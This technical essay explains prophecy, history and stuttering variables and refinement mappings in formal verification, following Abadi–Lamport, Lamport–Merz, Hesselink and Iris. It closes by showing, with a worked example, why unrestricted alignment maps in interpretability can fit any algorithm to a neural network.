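In their 2017 guide for TLA+ users, Lamport and Merz use a slightly more general rule, in which a prediction can be any condition on the next step of an action. For example, suppose a system repeatedly sends an integer and waits for someone to receive it. The lower-level specification picks each integer at the moment of sending. The higher-level one has a hidden variable z that already holds the next integer once the previous one has been received. *p* must therefore predict the next integer, and P is the set of all integers. The refinement mapping gives z the value of *p* between a receipt and the next sending.

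In this general form, the user must ensure that every step of a predicted action fits at least one value in P. The faulty *p* above violates this requirement because an undo step does not fit *do*. The requirement concerns steps of the original specification and does not involve the hiding quantifier, so the TLC model checker can test it on small instances. Lamport and Merz advise testing it before the refinement mapping.

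A prophecy variable can also hold many predictions at once. If the averaging machine keeps a queue of waiting integers, *p* can be a sequence with one entry per integer. If the queue is ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and *p* is ⟨do, undo, undo, do, undo⟩, the mapping gives the higher-level specification the queue ⟨3, 4⟩. The machine makes each prediction when the integer arrives, with both values allowed, and drops it when the output or undo occurs.

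### Predictions that cannot come true

If *p* may take any value in P, it may also predict something impossible. Lamport and Merz give an extreme example. Let S be a counter that starts at x = 0 and satisfies x′ = x + 1 at each step. Its next-state condition is logically equivalent to "x′ = x + 1 or false", so we can treat *false* as a second elementary action, which no step satisfies. Suppose we add a prophecy variable *p* that predicts which action comes next, with *go* for x′ = x + 1 and *stop* for *false*. Whenever *p* is *stop*, the counter cannot take another step, because that step would have to satisfy *false*.

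The enlarged counter then stutters for ever. S already allows the counter to stop at any time, so a false prophecy adds no new behaviour. The enlarged counter also keeps every behaviour of S, because whether x goes up to 4 or to a million, setting *p* to *go* at every step reproduces that behaviour.

The faulty counter that stopped at 3 also got stuck, but there every possible value of *a* blocked the step to 4. With *go* and *stop*, only some assignments block the step, and AV2 requires just one that allows it.

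Suppose we now require the counter to keep counting by adding the liveness condition to the unchanged state machine for S and *p*. The state machine still lets *p* become *stop*, but any behaviour in which it does so violates the liveness condition. The full specification therefore allows only behaviours in which the counter runs for ever and *p* is always *go*. Hiding *p* still gives back the original specification.

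However, the resulting specification is not machine closed, because its liveness condition also forbids setting *p* to *stop* at a particular moment. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2014) defines a specification as machine closed if every finite run that its state machine allows can be extended to a full behaviour that also meets the liveness condition. The run consisting of the single state x = 0, p = stop has no such extension.

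This would be a serious defect in a design. An engineer who built the system one step at a time, following *Next*, could reach a state from which the liveness condition cannot be met. Lamport and Merz say that nobody should describe how a system works in this way. (Hesselink encourages specifications that are not machine closed wherever they are clearer.) But the counter with *p* exists only for the proof, so it does not matter that one could not generate its behaviours by choosing values of *p* blindly.

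### The original conditions and why they need finiteness

The prophecy variables that Abadi and Lamport introduced in 1988 are history variables with time reversed. Abadi illustrates this in his later paper. A history variable h that records the largest value of x so far obeys h′ = max(h, x′), which computes the new value of h from the old one. A prophecy variable for the largest value of x from now on would obey h = max(h′, x), which computes the old value from the new one.

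In the 1988 definition, a state of the enlarged specification is a pair (s, p), where s is a state of the original and p is a value of the added variable (condition P1). For variables that add no stuttering steps, the other conditions are:

- P2′: (s, p) is a starting state exactly when s is one.
- P3: Every step of the enlarged specification is a step of the original, or a stuttering step, once we ignore p.
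- P4′: If the original can step from s to s′, and (s′, p′) is a state of the enlarged specification, then there is a p such that the enlarged specification can step from (s, p) to (s′, p′).
- P5: The liveness condition stays the same.
- P6: Each s occurs with at least one value of p, and with only finitely many.

P4′ reverses the direction of condition H4 for history variables, so it starts from a value after the step and requires one before it. P6 has no counterpart for history variables. It is needed because every behaviour has a first state, but many have no last state from which to work backwards.

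Abadi and Lamport show what goes wrong without it, using a counter that starts at 0 and may stop at any point or go on for ever. They add a natural number p that predicts the greatest number of steps still to come. Each step lowers p by 1, and when p is 0 the counter can't move. This satisfies P4′, since a step that ends with p equal to j can always start from j + 1. If the counter can't go past 9, p needs only the values 0 to 9, and no behaviour is lost. But if there is no limit, the initial value of p can be any natural number. Whatever number n it starts with, the counter halts after at most n steps, so adding p rules out the behaviour in which the counter goes on for ever.

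Every finite part of the lost behaviour has a suitable starting value of p. For example, a run of a thousand steps works if p starts at 1,000 or more. But no single starting value works for all lengths.

P6 closes this gap using König's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees and graphs. Given a behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the original specification, we list all the values of p that sᵢ can have at each position i, and draw an arrow from a value at one position to a value at the next if the enlarged specification allows that step. By P4′, we can follow arrows backwards from any value at position n to position 0. So there are paths of every finite length from position 0, but we need an infinite one.

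By P6, there are only finitely many values at position 0, so at least one of them must start arbitrarily long paths. We choose such a value. It has arrows to only finitely many values at position 1, so at least one of those must also start arbitrarily long paths. We choose that one and repeat the argument at each later position. The chosen values form an infinite path, which is the assignment that AV2 needs. In the counter without a limit, the argument fails at the first choice, because there are infinitely many starting values and the paths from each have a maximum length.

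Hesselink objects that the finiteness condition excludes reasonable proofs. One can say that computer memory is finite anyway, but suppose a prophecy has to guess the sequence number of a transaction in a database. To make the set of guesses finite, we would have to limit the number of transactions in the specification, when we would rather specify that the database can run indefinitely. (His alternative is a variable chosen once and for all at the start, which belongs with the question of when a refinement mapping must exist.)

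Condition P6 can complicate a proof even when it can be met. Abadi discusses a system that privately chooses integers in ascending order and publishes them one by one, always the largest pending one first. It may also undo any pending choices. His prophecy variable D is the set of integers that the system will never undo, and it has infinitely many possible values for each state. He could have restricted D to integers that the system has already chosen, but this would have complicated the definitions and every proof that used them. Instead, he does most of the proof with the unrestricted D, then treats two values of D as the same if they contain the same pending integers, since the refinement mapping depends only on those. Only finitely many integers are pending at any time, so this leaves finitely many cases and P6 holds.

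In 2020, Lamport and Merz called the original prophecy variables elegant but difficult to use (Lamport and Merz). They found it hard to define the right variable even in simple examples, and never managed it for a realistic example. Abadi's techniques did not make this easy enough for them, but his paper prompted them to look at the problem again. It helped to treat a prediction as being about the next step of certain actions. One then no longer has to work out how the prediction at one moment follows from the prediction at the next.

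The newer rule also has no finiteness condition. In the example of sending integers, every state has infinitely many possible predictions. König's lemma isn't needed because each prediction concerns a single step, and once that step has occurred the next prediction can be anything. In the counter without a limit, by contrast, the first value of p restricts the whole future. The newer rule would not allow p, because p falls by 1 at each step and the rule requires either a free choice or no change.

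### Adding steps with stuttering variables

The 1988 prophecy variables could also add the stuttering steps that AV2 allows. Lamport and Merz use a separate stuttering variable for this.

The simplest kind is a countdown. To add four stuttering steps after each step of some action, let *s* start at 0, and let the original actions occur only when *s* is 0. The chosen action sets *s* to 4. While *s* is positive, the only permitted step lowers it by 1 and leaves every other variable unchanged. In the hour-clock example, a countdown supplies the 59 missing steps before each change of hour, and the refinement mapping computes the minutes from *s*.

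Lamport and Merz point out two ways that adding stuttering steps can go wrong. If the countdown never finishes, the system stutters forever and its later behaviour is lost. The same happens if we put the stuttering steps before an action that is impossible when they end. We must therefore show that the countdown always ends, and start it only when the action could occur immediately.

A stuttering variable can replace the prophecy variable in the undo example. We add one stuttering step just before each output and map that step to the input's arrival. An input that C later undoes then never appears in Ã. This relies on the user not seeing inputs, which Lamport and Merz concede is unrealistic.

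It also fails in Abadi's system of ascending integers. Suppose the system has published 4, and 2 and 3 are pending. If we delay the pending choices, the higher-level specification has chosen only 4. The lower-level system may now publish 3 and then 2, but the higher-level specification can no longer choose them, since each new choice must be larger than all the integers published or pending. If we don't delay them, the lower-level system may undo 3 and publish 2, but the higher-level specification has to publish 3 first. So we need to know now which pending integers will survive.

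### A snapshot of shared memory

Prophecy is also necessary for algorithms that people have published and used. One, by Yehuda Afek and colleagues, takes a snapshot of memory that several processes share. Each writer has its own register, and a reader must return the values that all the registers held at one instant, but it can read only one at a time. In the simplified version that Lamport and Merz study, the reader goes through all the registers repeatedly until two successive passes match, then returns those values. Each write carries a number, so the reader can detect when a writer has written the same value twice.

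The specification for such an algorithm is *linearizability*, which requires each operation to appear to take effect in a single step between its beginning and end. In the higher-level specification, this step is internal. A refinement mapping must therefore determine, in each state of the algorithm, whether a given read has already taken effect.

Suppose a reader has finished its first pass and has started its second by looking at writer w's register, which has not changed. Now w writes a new value. There are two ways to continue:

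- If nobody else writes, the second pass agrees with the first, and the reader returns w's old value. The read must have taken effect before w's write.
- If another writer u changes its register before the reader gets there, the passes disagree. The reader makes two more passes and returns w's new value. The read must take effect after w's write.

When w writes, the algorithm's state and history are the same in both cases, and only what u does later determines which case holds.

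Lamport and Merz split the proof in two. They write an intermediate specification that keeps, for each reader, a list of all the snapshots the reader could return. The list starts with the memory contents when the read begins, and every write adds an entry. The read can return any entry when it ends. A history variable is enough to show that the algorithm implements this specification, since the list only records the past.

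To get from there to the original specification, they add a prophecy variable that predicts which entry each reader will return. At the start of a read, the prediction may be any positive integer. If it is 7 and the list never reaches seven entries, the read cannot finish, so this is another impossible prediction that does no harm. A stuttering variable then adds a step immediately after the predicted entry joins the list, and the mapping treats this step as the point where the read takes effect. If a single write adds the predicted entry for several readers, the stuttering variable adds one such step for each reader.

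A queue algorithm by Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing has a similar difficulty. The specification stores items in a definite order, but processes can insert items at overlapping times, so their order may not be settled yet. Lamport and Merz again use an intermediate specification, which records only the constraints on the order. A prophecy variable then predicts the order in which processes will remove the items. Herlihy and Wing presented the example before prophecy variables existed, and Lamport remembers realising that the new variables could handle it.

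### Prophecy in program logics

Many verifiers work directly on program code instead of on a state machine, using a logic that derives what holds after each instruction from what held before it. *The Future is Ours* (Jung, Lepigre and colleagues, 2020) added prophecy variables to Iris, a logic of this kind for concurrent programs.

One of their examples is a lazy coin. The program creates the coin but flips it only when someone first reads it, and every later read returns the same result. A user can't distinguish this from a coin flipped at the start, so we would like to prove that every new coin has some value b that all reads return. But when the program creates the coin, there is no b yet.

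Jung and colleagues add two ghost instructions to the code. The first creates a prophecy when the program creates the coin, and the person writing the proof learns that the prophecy will resolve to some value v. On the first read, the second instruction resolves the prophecy to the result of the flip, r, and the prover learns that v = r. So b can be v from the beginning.

Prophecy variables would be unsound if a program could resolve the same prophecy twice. If one thread resolved it to heads and another to tails, the predicted value v would have to equal both, and one could prove anything from that contradiction. Iris prevents this by treating the right to resolve a prophecy as a resource with a single owner. The prover receives this right when the program creates the prophecy and must give it up when the program resolves the prophecy. For a series of predictions, a variant returns the right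 after each resolution, along with the remaining predictions.

The prover may also reach a point where v is heads but the program has just flipped tails, and Iris lets them dismiss this case as impossible. They still have to deal with the case in which both are tails, because they don't get to choose v and the proof has to work for whatever value it has. This is how the step differs from the faulty *p* that allowed only *do*, which also got rid of awkward runs.

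The soundness proof has the same structure as the argument for AV2 above. Jung and colleagues take an execution of the program, read off the values to which it resolves each prophecy, and use these as the predictions. Every prediction is then correct, because the execution came first. They also prove that erasing the ghost instructions does not change what the program does.

Suppose several threads race to update a location and the proof depends on predicting which will succeed first. If a thread updated the location in one step and resolved the prophecy in the next, another thread could act in between, and the order of the resolutions might not match the order of the updates. Iris therefore has an instruction that does both in a single step.

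An error in earlier work shows why all this was worth proving in detail. In a 2008 thesis, Viktor Vafeiadis used prophecy variables to verify a concurrent data structure called RDCSS. He justified them by citing Abadi and Lamport's paper, without working out how they fitted into his own logic. In 2012 Zhang and colleagues formalized prophecy variables but allowed predictions only about steps in the same block of code, which they believed was enough for Vafeiadis's proof. Jung and colleagues later found that the proof was wrong in how it used prophecy variables, and Vafeiadis confirmed the error. Jung and colleagues argue that verifying RDCSS seems to require predicting what other threads will do, which the block restriction rules out.

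Their own proofs cover RDCSS, an atomic snapshot and the Herlihy–Wing queue, and the Coq proof assistant has checked them and the soundness of the logic. The proofs establish only safety properties, so a program that meets its specification in this sense might still run forever.

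## When a refinement mapping must exist, and what its existence shows

Abadi and Lamport listed three reasons why a refinement mapping from S1 to S2 might not exist even though S1 implements S2. S2 may store facts about the past that S1 discards, it may make a choice earlier than S1 does, or it may take more steps. History, prophecy and stuttering variables handle these cases respectively (in 1988, prophecy variables also handled the third). For a large class of specifications, the completeness theorem rules out any other obstacle that auxiliary variables cannot remove.

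### The theorem of 1988 and its three conditions

Suppose that S1 implements S2, and that:

1. S1 is machine closed.
2. S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism.
3. S2 is internally continuous.

Then one can add a history variable to S1, and a prophecy variable to the result, so that a refinement mapping exists from the enlarged specification to S2. For each condition, Abadi and Lamport give a case where the condition does not hold and the theorem's conclusion fails, even though S1 implements S2.

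*Machine closure*, which the counter with *go* and *stop* lacked, means that every finite run of S1's state machine can be extended to a behaviour that also meets S1's extra condition (usually a liveness condition). To see why this matters, let S2 be a counter x that starts at 0 and rises by 1. Let the state machine of S1 allow x to start anywhere and change in any way, and let the extra condition of S1 demand that x start at 0 and change only by rising by 1. The two specifications allow the same behaviours. But the state machine of S1 allows a step from 5 to 3, and a mapping can't alter x because x is external, so it would have to find such a step in S2. Auxiliary variables do not help, because one adds them to the state machine without using the extra condition, and a sound one can't remove the step. (Abadi and Lamport argue this for an arbitrary state machine. The counter is just a simple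 instance.)

*Finite invisible nondeterminism* means that any finite part of an external behaviour of S2 is compatible with only finitely many histories of its internal variables, if we ignore stuttering. Let S2 be the counter whose internal variable y holds a prediction of how many steps remain, with no upper limit. Each step lowers y by 1, and the counter stops when y reaches 0. This S2 violates the condition. S1 has only x, which rises by 1 at each step, and an extra condition that x eventually stops changing. Both specifications allow x to count up to any number and then stop.

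A mapping from S1 to S2 needs a value for y at the start, so S1 needs a prophecy variable. The 1988 rules allow it only finitely many values in each state, so the mapping can give y only finitely many starting values. Let the largest be Y. S1 has a behaviour that counts to Y + 1, and no starting value of y covers it. (Lamport and Merz write that S1 lacks the finiteness condition in this example, but it is S2 that lacks it.)

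Abadi and Lamport also had a more general reason to dislike specifications like this S2. S2 consists of a state machine alone, and a state machine should express only safety (that nothing bad happens). But the hidden choice of y forces x to stop eventually, which is a liveness requirement.

*Internal continuity* means that if S2 forbids a complete behaviour, we can determine this from the behaviour's external part, which may be infinite, and some finite portion of the complete behaviour. Let S1 be a counter that may stop or run for ever, and let S2 be the same counter with a hidden Boolean b that never changes and must be true if the counter stops and false if it runs for ever. S2 is not internally continuous, because it forbids a counter that runs for ever with b true but allows the external part of that behaviour and every finite portion of it, since the counter might still stop later.

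Adding a prophecy variable that obeys the 1988 rules cannot produce a refinement mapping here, even if the variable is meant to predict whether the counter will stop. Suppose such a mapping existed. For each number i, the enlarged S1 has a behaviour that stops at i, and the mapping must make b true throughout that behaviour. Because the prophecy variable has only finitely many possible values in each state, the argument from König's lemma gives a behaviour in which the counter never stops, but whose states all occur in behaviours that do stop. The mapping therefore makes b true in every state of this behaviour, and S2 forbids the resulting behaviour.

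### Where the proof uses the conditions

The proof of the theorem adds a history variable h that records every state so far. It then adds a prophecy variable p, which holds the beginning of some behaviour of S2 with the same external part as h. The mapping returns the last state in p.

Machine closure ensures that every h is the beginning of a complete behaviour of S1. Since S1 implements S2, at least one p must match each h. Finite invisible nondeterminism ensures that only finitely many do, as the rules for prophecy variables require. Over the whole run, the mapping produces an infinite sequence of S2 states, and internal continuity guarantees that this sequence satisfies the extra condition of S2 as well as following its state machine.

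The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since any specification implements itself under the identity mapping even if it violates them. Abadi and Lamport proved that every safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism, that specifications of safety properties are always internally continuous, and that every property has a machine-closed specification. With suitably written specifications, one can therefore always prove safety with a refinement mapping. They did not know whether anything similar held for liveness.

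### A value chosen once for the whole run

Hesselink removed the need for the finiteness condition and machine closure. His *eternity variable* gets its value before the run begins and never changes. A relation between states and values determines which values are acceptable in each state, and we discard any behaviour in which the chosen value is unacceptable in some state. To show that the variable is sound, we prove that every behaviour of the original specification has at least one value that is acceptable in all its states. Assigning that value throughout the behaviour gives AV2 without König's lemma, so the variable can have infinitely many possible values.

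Lamport and Merz later pointed out that the temporal logic in which they write specifications already has what is needed, because its formulas can say "for some constant n", as in ordinary mathematics. They call a constant used for prediction a *prophecy constant*. It needs no soundness rule of its own, because if S1 implies that some n has a certain property, we may take an arbitrary n with that property and prove S2 from S1 and that property.

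In the counter with the hidden y, every behaviour of S1 stops, so x never exceeds some n. We fix such an n and let the mapping set y to n − x. If the counter stops at 3 and n is 3, y runs 3, 2, 1, 0. If n is 5, y runs 5, 4, 3, 2 and stays there, which S2 also permits because it allows the counter to stop early. For the counter with the hidden Boolean b, the constant is true if the counter eventually stops and false otherwise, and the mapping sets b to it.

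A single constant can also hold infinitely many predictions. In Hesselink's example, a counter j repeatedly climbs and falls back to 0. The higher-level specification fixes the height of each climb at its start, whereas the lower-level one leaves it open until j falls. His eternity variable is an infinite array m that lists the heights of all the climbs. A history array q records each height when the climb ends, and a value of m is acceptable if it agrees with q on the climbs completed so far. Because j falls infinitely often, q eventually determines every entry of m, which gives a suitable m for every behaviour.

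### The lookup proof

If a constant can hold an infinite array, it can also hold a complete behaviour. This is enough to prove completeness in general. Lamport and Merz, who adapted the proof from Hesselink's, proceed roughly as follows:

1. If S1 might halt, add a variable that keeps changing for ever, so that it never does.
2. Add a history variable h that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every step.
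3. Introduce a prophecy constant σ, which is a complete behaviour of S1, and require the current state always to be the state at position h in σ. This excludes nothing, because any behaviour of S1 can itself serve as σ.
4. Since S1 implements S2, each σ has at least one matching behaviour of S2, with values for the internal variables and the same external part. Choose one and call it f(σ).
5. Map the current state to the state at position h in f(σ).

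If f(σ) takes more steps than σ, a stuttering variable adds the missing steps and the position has to be adjusted. Otherwise there is almost nothing to check. The mapping starts at the first state of f(σ) and moves to the next state at each step. S2 allows these steps because f(σ) is a behaviour of S2.

None of the three conditions is needed. There can be any number of possible σ. The mapping takes its values from a behaviour that satisfies all of S2, including any liveness requirement, so the argument doesn't depend on a limit of finite pieces. Since σ satisfies all of S1, it can't be a run that S1's state machine allows but its extra condition forbids. In the first example, no σ contains the step from 5 to 3. The mapping has to work only for steps that occur in complete behaviours of S1, which is a weaker requirement than Abadi and Lamport's.

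Step 1 replaces Hesselink's requirement that S2 be allowed to stop whenever S1 may stop. He had overlooked this requirement in an earlier conference version, so its completeness theorem was wrong, and he noticed only after the proceedings were in print.

Lamport and Merz show that a prophecy variable can replace the constant. The prophecy variable holds an infinite sequence of predicted states and drops the first one at each step, while a history variable collects the states that have occurred. Joining the two sequences gives the same σ at every moment. If a prediction is wrong, the enlarged specification gets stuck, and since S1 never halts, the proof need not cover that run.

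We can apply the lookup proof to the averaging machine with an undo action. C receives 3, 7 and −2 and undoes the 7, and only *out* is visible. The table compares the earlier mapping, which used a prophecy variable, with one that the lookup proof could equally well produce:

| h | *in* in C | *out* | *in* for Ã, prophecy variable | *in* for Ã, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rdy | 0 | rdy | rdy |
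| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | rdy | 3 | rdy | rdy |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | rdy | −2 |
| 5 | rdy | 3 | rdy | −2 |
| 6 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | rdy | ½ | rdy | rdy |

The last two columns are both legitimate. Ã may receive −2 early and wait, since nobody outside can see when an input arrives. But in the fourth row, C holds a 7 and has not yet received −2, while the lookup mapping has Ã already holding −2. The proof requires only that f(σ) produce the right outputs, not that the internal states of the two machines correspond in any other way.

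### What the existence of a mapping tells us

If we can add sound auxiliary variables to S1 and find a refinement mapping from the result to S2, then S1 implements S2, by the argument from AV2. Conversely, if S1 implements S2, the lookup proof shows that such variables and such a mapping exist, provided the language is expressive enough to define the variables the proof uses.

The existence of a mapping therefore shows only that S2 allows every external behaviour of S1. S1 may keep nothing that resembles the internal variables of S2, and it may work in a different way.

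Hesselink proves a similar equivalence for what he calls simulations. These are relations between the states of two specifications, so one lower-level state may correspond to several higher-level ones. A relation is a simulation if every lower-level behaviour has a higher-level behaviour that corresponds to it state by state. In the version without added stuttering steps, the lower-level specification implements the higher-level one exactly when there is a simulation that relates only states with the same visible part. To prove that such a simulation exists whenever the implementation holds, he simply relates every pair of states with the same visible part.

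He remarks that the mere existence of a simulation "does not imply much", because adding pairs to a simulation always gives another simulation. Without the requirement about visible parts, relating every state of S1 to every state of S2 would be a simulation as long as S2 had any behaviour. The requirement ensures that a simulation exists only if S1 implements S2.

Implementation is still a demanding condition that many pairs of specifications fail. If S1 in the example with the hidden y is instead a counter that may also run for ever, every finite run of S1 is a possible run of S2, and S2 lacks only the external behaviour in which x never stops rising. That behaviour alone prevents any sound enlargement of S1 from having a refinement mapping to S2. The lookup proof fails at step 4 because no f(σ) exists for that behaviour. An unsound variable could remove the behaviour and make a mapping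 possible, so the equivalence depends on the soundness conditions.

### What a particular mapping adds

The lookup proof can't help someone find out whether S1 implements S2, because step 4 assumes that it does. Abadi and Lamport had already sketched a very similar construction in 1988, in which a variable holds a complete behaviour of S2 and a counter picks out the current state. They called the resulting theorem "of little practical value", because proving the variable sound would have been circular. Lamport and Merz take σ from S1 instead, which makes the variable trivially sound, but they still have to assume that S1 implements S2 in order to choose f(σ).

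Lamport and Merz wrote in their 2020 preprint that the construction "just places a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof" and defeats the purpose of refinement mappings, which is to avoid reasoning about entire behaviours. A lookup mapping is formally a function of the current state, but only because the state now contains the entire behaviour. They added that a tool such as a model checker would have to handle impossibly complex states.

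In the version published in 2022, Lamport and Merz direct the criticism at anyone who tries to imitate the proof in practice. They also call such completeness results important, because the results show that a proof method has no inherent limitations. This seems right, since a verifier who fails to find a mapping for a correct system knows that the failure is not due to the method.

A verifier can write down a readable mapping before knowing whether S1 implements S2, then find out by checking the initial states and the steps. If a step fails, it shows where to look for the problem, which may be an error in the system or the mapping, or a missing invariant. A readable mapping can also help explain why the system works. In the snapshot algorithm, it identifies when each read takes effect. In the undo example, it treats an input that C will undo as one that never arrived. The lookup mapping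 also proves implementation, but it contains neither explanation.

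## Why an unrestricted alignment map fits any algorithm to any network

In verification, a lookup mapping exists only if the lower-level specification implements the higher-level one, which is what the verifier wants to know. In interpretability, by contrast, a lookup construction gives an alignment map for almost any algorithm that produces the same answers as the network, however the network computes them.

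### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that if a network and an algorithm meet five assumptions, the algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network.

"Distributed" means the abstraction uses an alignment map φ for each layer. "Input-restricted" means a researcher may set coordinates only to values that arise when the network runs on some actual input. That run may include interventions in earlier layers, provided they obey the same rule. The theorem guarantees that every such intervention on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. It does not cover an intervention that sets a coordinate to 2.5 if no run produces 2.5.

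Apart from being invertible, φ can be anything. It need not be continuous, and nobody has to be able to find it.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of families of maps: if the family includes arbitrary non-linear bijections, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. "Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes, because the theorem fixes how to read the network's outputs.

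### The five assumptions

1. There are at most countably many inputs.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some activation vector makes that output strictly more probable than all the others.
4. The algorithm's graph fits into the network. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, a variable comes in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
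5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It needs activation vectors that no input produces, and with uncountably many inputs there might be none. Finite strings over a fixed vocabulary are countable, and there are only finitely many images of a given size. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that real-valued inputs are not countable, and their own version of the hierarchical equality task has such inputs, each consisting of 16 real numbers.

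The theorem does not account for the finite precision of numbers on a computer, which makes both the possible inputs and the possible activations finite in number. The proof requires a coordinate to have a different value for every possible prompt, but a 32-bit coordinate has at most about 4.3 billion values, which is too few.

The paper proves that a transformer with random real-valued weights produces distinct activations for distinct inputs with probability 1. Roughly, the weights that give two particular inputs the same activations have probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero. The proof covers transformers before training. The 2026 paper treats the property as true of transformers in general, citing this proof and 2025 work by Nikolaou and colleagues.

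Other networks can merge inputs. The small hierarchical equality network that we ran by hand does so, because its first hidden layer stores only differences within each pair. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both produce the hidden-layer values (0, 0, 0, 0).

This means that no alignment map at this layer, however complicated, can fit an algorithm that copies the first item into an inner variable and does everything else in the final step. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 0, 0). Once the source's 0 replaces the base's first item, the algorithm compares 0 with 1 and 0 with 0, so it predicts False. But the base and source have identical activations, so they have identical latent coordinates under every φ. Copying coordinates from one to the other changes nothing, and the network still outputs True.

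A network that discards information can therefore fail even the unrestricted test. Assumption 2 excludes such networks.

A language model may have far more possible output tokens than dimensions in its last hidden layer, so some tokens might never be the most probable, a problem known as the softmax bottleneck. If an intervention on the algorithm required such a token, the construction would have no activation vector to use. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that the problem is rare in practice.

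The network must have room for the algorithm's graph. An algorithm with ten successive inner variables doesn't fit into a network with three hidden layers, but most proposed algorithms are tiny compared with modern networks. A layer also needs a spare coordinate. Otherwise an intervention could replace the whole layer and erase everything about the base input, so the network could give only the source's answer.

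If no coordinate changes, applying φ and then its inverse restores the original activations, so the network gives its original answer. If that answer is wrong, no choice of φ can correct it.

### The proof for a single layer

Suppose the algorithm has one inner variable, V, and we look for it in a layer with two units. We reserve the first latent coordinate for V and keep the second as the spare. The construction has four steps.

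**Label the natural states.** A natural state is one that the network reaches on some input without intervention. Number the inputs, and let φ send the state for input k to the coordinates (k, k). Each coordinate by itself now identifies the input. This uses Assumptions 1 and 2. (Sutter and colleagues allow any labelling in which no two states share a value in any coordinate. Numbering is the simplest.)

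The abstraction map τ has to turn V's coordinate, the number k, into a value of V. We define τ to look up input k, run the algorithm on that input as far as V, and return the result. We can do this because τ may be any function, but it means that all the computation of V takes place in τ.

An interchange with source s and base b copies the first coordinate and produces (s, b). If s and b differ, no input has this mixed combination of coordinates, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The pair (s, b) identifies both inputs, so we can work out the output that the algorithm predicts. We then choose an unused activation vector from which the network gives that output.

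We also need enough unused vectors. Assumption 3 supplies one vector that makes the output strictly more probable than any other. Because the later layers are continuous, small enough changes to this vector leave the output the same, so every vector in some ball around it gives that output. The ball contains uncountably many vectors, and the inputs and mixed combinations use only countably many.

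**Completing the map.** So far φ is defined only on the natural states and the chosen vectors, but it has to be an invertible function on the whole space. The procedure in the paper traces the map backwards until it finds a free vector. With infinitely many inputs this search could run forever, but the conclusion still holds. We have used only countably many activation vectors and coordinates, so what remains on each side has as many points as the whole space, and we can pair the remaining points one-to-one.

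### Sixteen combinations by hand

The network for "p and q" from the first section is small enough for us to do all of this explicitly. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if their sum is more than 1.8.

| Number | p, q | Activations | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | False |
| 2 | 0, 1 | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| 3 | 1, 0 | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | False |
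| 4 | 1, 1 | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

With four possible sources and four possible bases, interchanges produce 16 combinations of coordinates. Four of them, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), are natural, and the other twelve arise only through interventions.

We start with a sensible algorithm that copies p into an inner variable P and then outputs "P and q". When we run it on base b but set P to its value from source s, it predicts True if p is 1 in s and q is 1 in b.

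Each of the twelve mixed combinations is assigned activations using the two-digit number formed by writing s and then b. The first unit gets that number if the algorithm predicts True and its negative if the algorithm predicts False. The second unit is always 0. For example, (3, 2) becomes the activations (32, 0), whose sum is well above 1.8, and (2, 3) becomes (−23, 0), whose sum is well below it. All twelve vectors are different, and none is a natural state.

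The table shows the value of the first unit:

| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | natural | −12 | −13 | −14 |
| Source 2 | −21 | natural | −23 | −24 |
| Source 3 | −31 | 32 | natural | 34 |
| Source 4 | −41 | 42 | −43 | natural |

In one case, the base is input 2, with p = 0 and q = 1, and the source is input 3, with p = 1 and q = 0. The algorithm takes p from the source and q from the base, so it predicts True. In the network, the base has the coordinates (2, 2) and the source has (3, 3). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (3, 2), which φ⁻¹ maps to the activations (32, 0), and the network outputs True. The network's output and the algorithm's prediction also match in the other 15 cases, so IIA is 100%.

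A rotation achieves the same score for this algorithm. If we undo the network's 20-degree rotation and replace p, the result is always the state for one of the four inputs. In our example, it is (0.60, 1.28), the state for input 4. The lookup map instead moves the network to (32, 0), far from any state it reaches on its own.

Now consider a rival algorithm for the same task. It has an inner variable E, which is true if p and q are equal, and it outputs "E and p". This is also correct on all four inputs. Under an interchange, it predicts True if p and q are equal in the source and p is 1 in the base. We leave the network and the labels of the natural states as they were, and change only the signs:

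| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | natural | −12 | 13 | 14 |
| Source 2 | −21 | natural | −23 | −24 |
| Source 3 | −31 | −32 | natural | −34 |
| Source 4 | −41 | −42 | 43 | natural |

IIA is again 100%. For the variable P, τ sends labels 3 and 4 to 1 and the others to 0. For E, it sends 1 and 4 to true and the others to false.

The hidden layer contains only a rotated copy of p and q, and the network never tests whether they are equal. An alignment map restricted to rotations would reveal this. With input 3 as the base and input 1 as the source, the rival algorithm predicts True, but no rotation can raise the sum of the patched activations above about 1.35.

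We could have filled the twelve cells in any of 2¹² = 4,096 ways, because each sign is independent of the others. Each way matches some algorithm for "p and q", since an inner variable that copies the whole input lets the final step treat every pair of source and base separately. All 4,096 pass the unrestricted test, so passing it is no evidence of which one the network resembles.

Requiring φ to be smooth would not help, because in two or more dimensions a smooth map with a smooth inverse can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length.

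### A high score for a network that fails the task

The example also shows that IIA depends little on Assumption 5. Suppose the network gave the wrong answer on all four inputs but could still produce both outputs from its hidden layer. The four natural combinations would be wrong, because φ cannot change them. We could still fill in the other twelve correctly, so IIA would be 75%.

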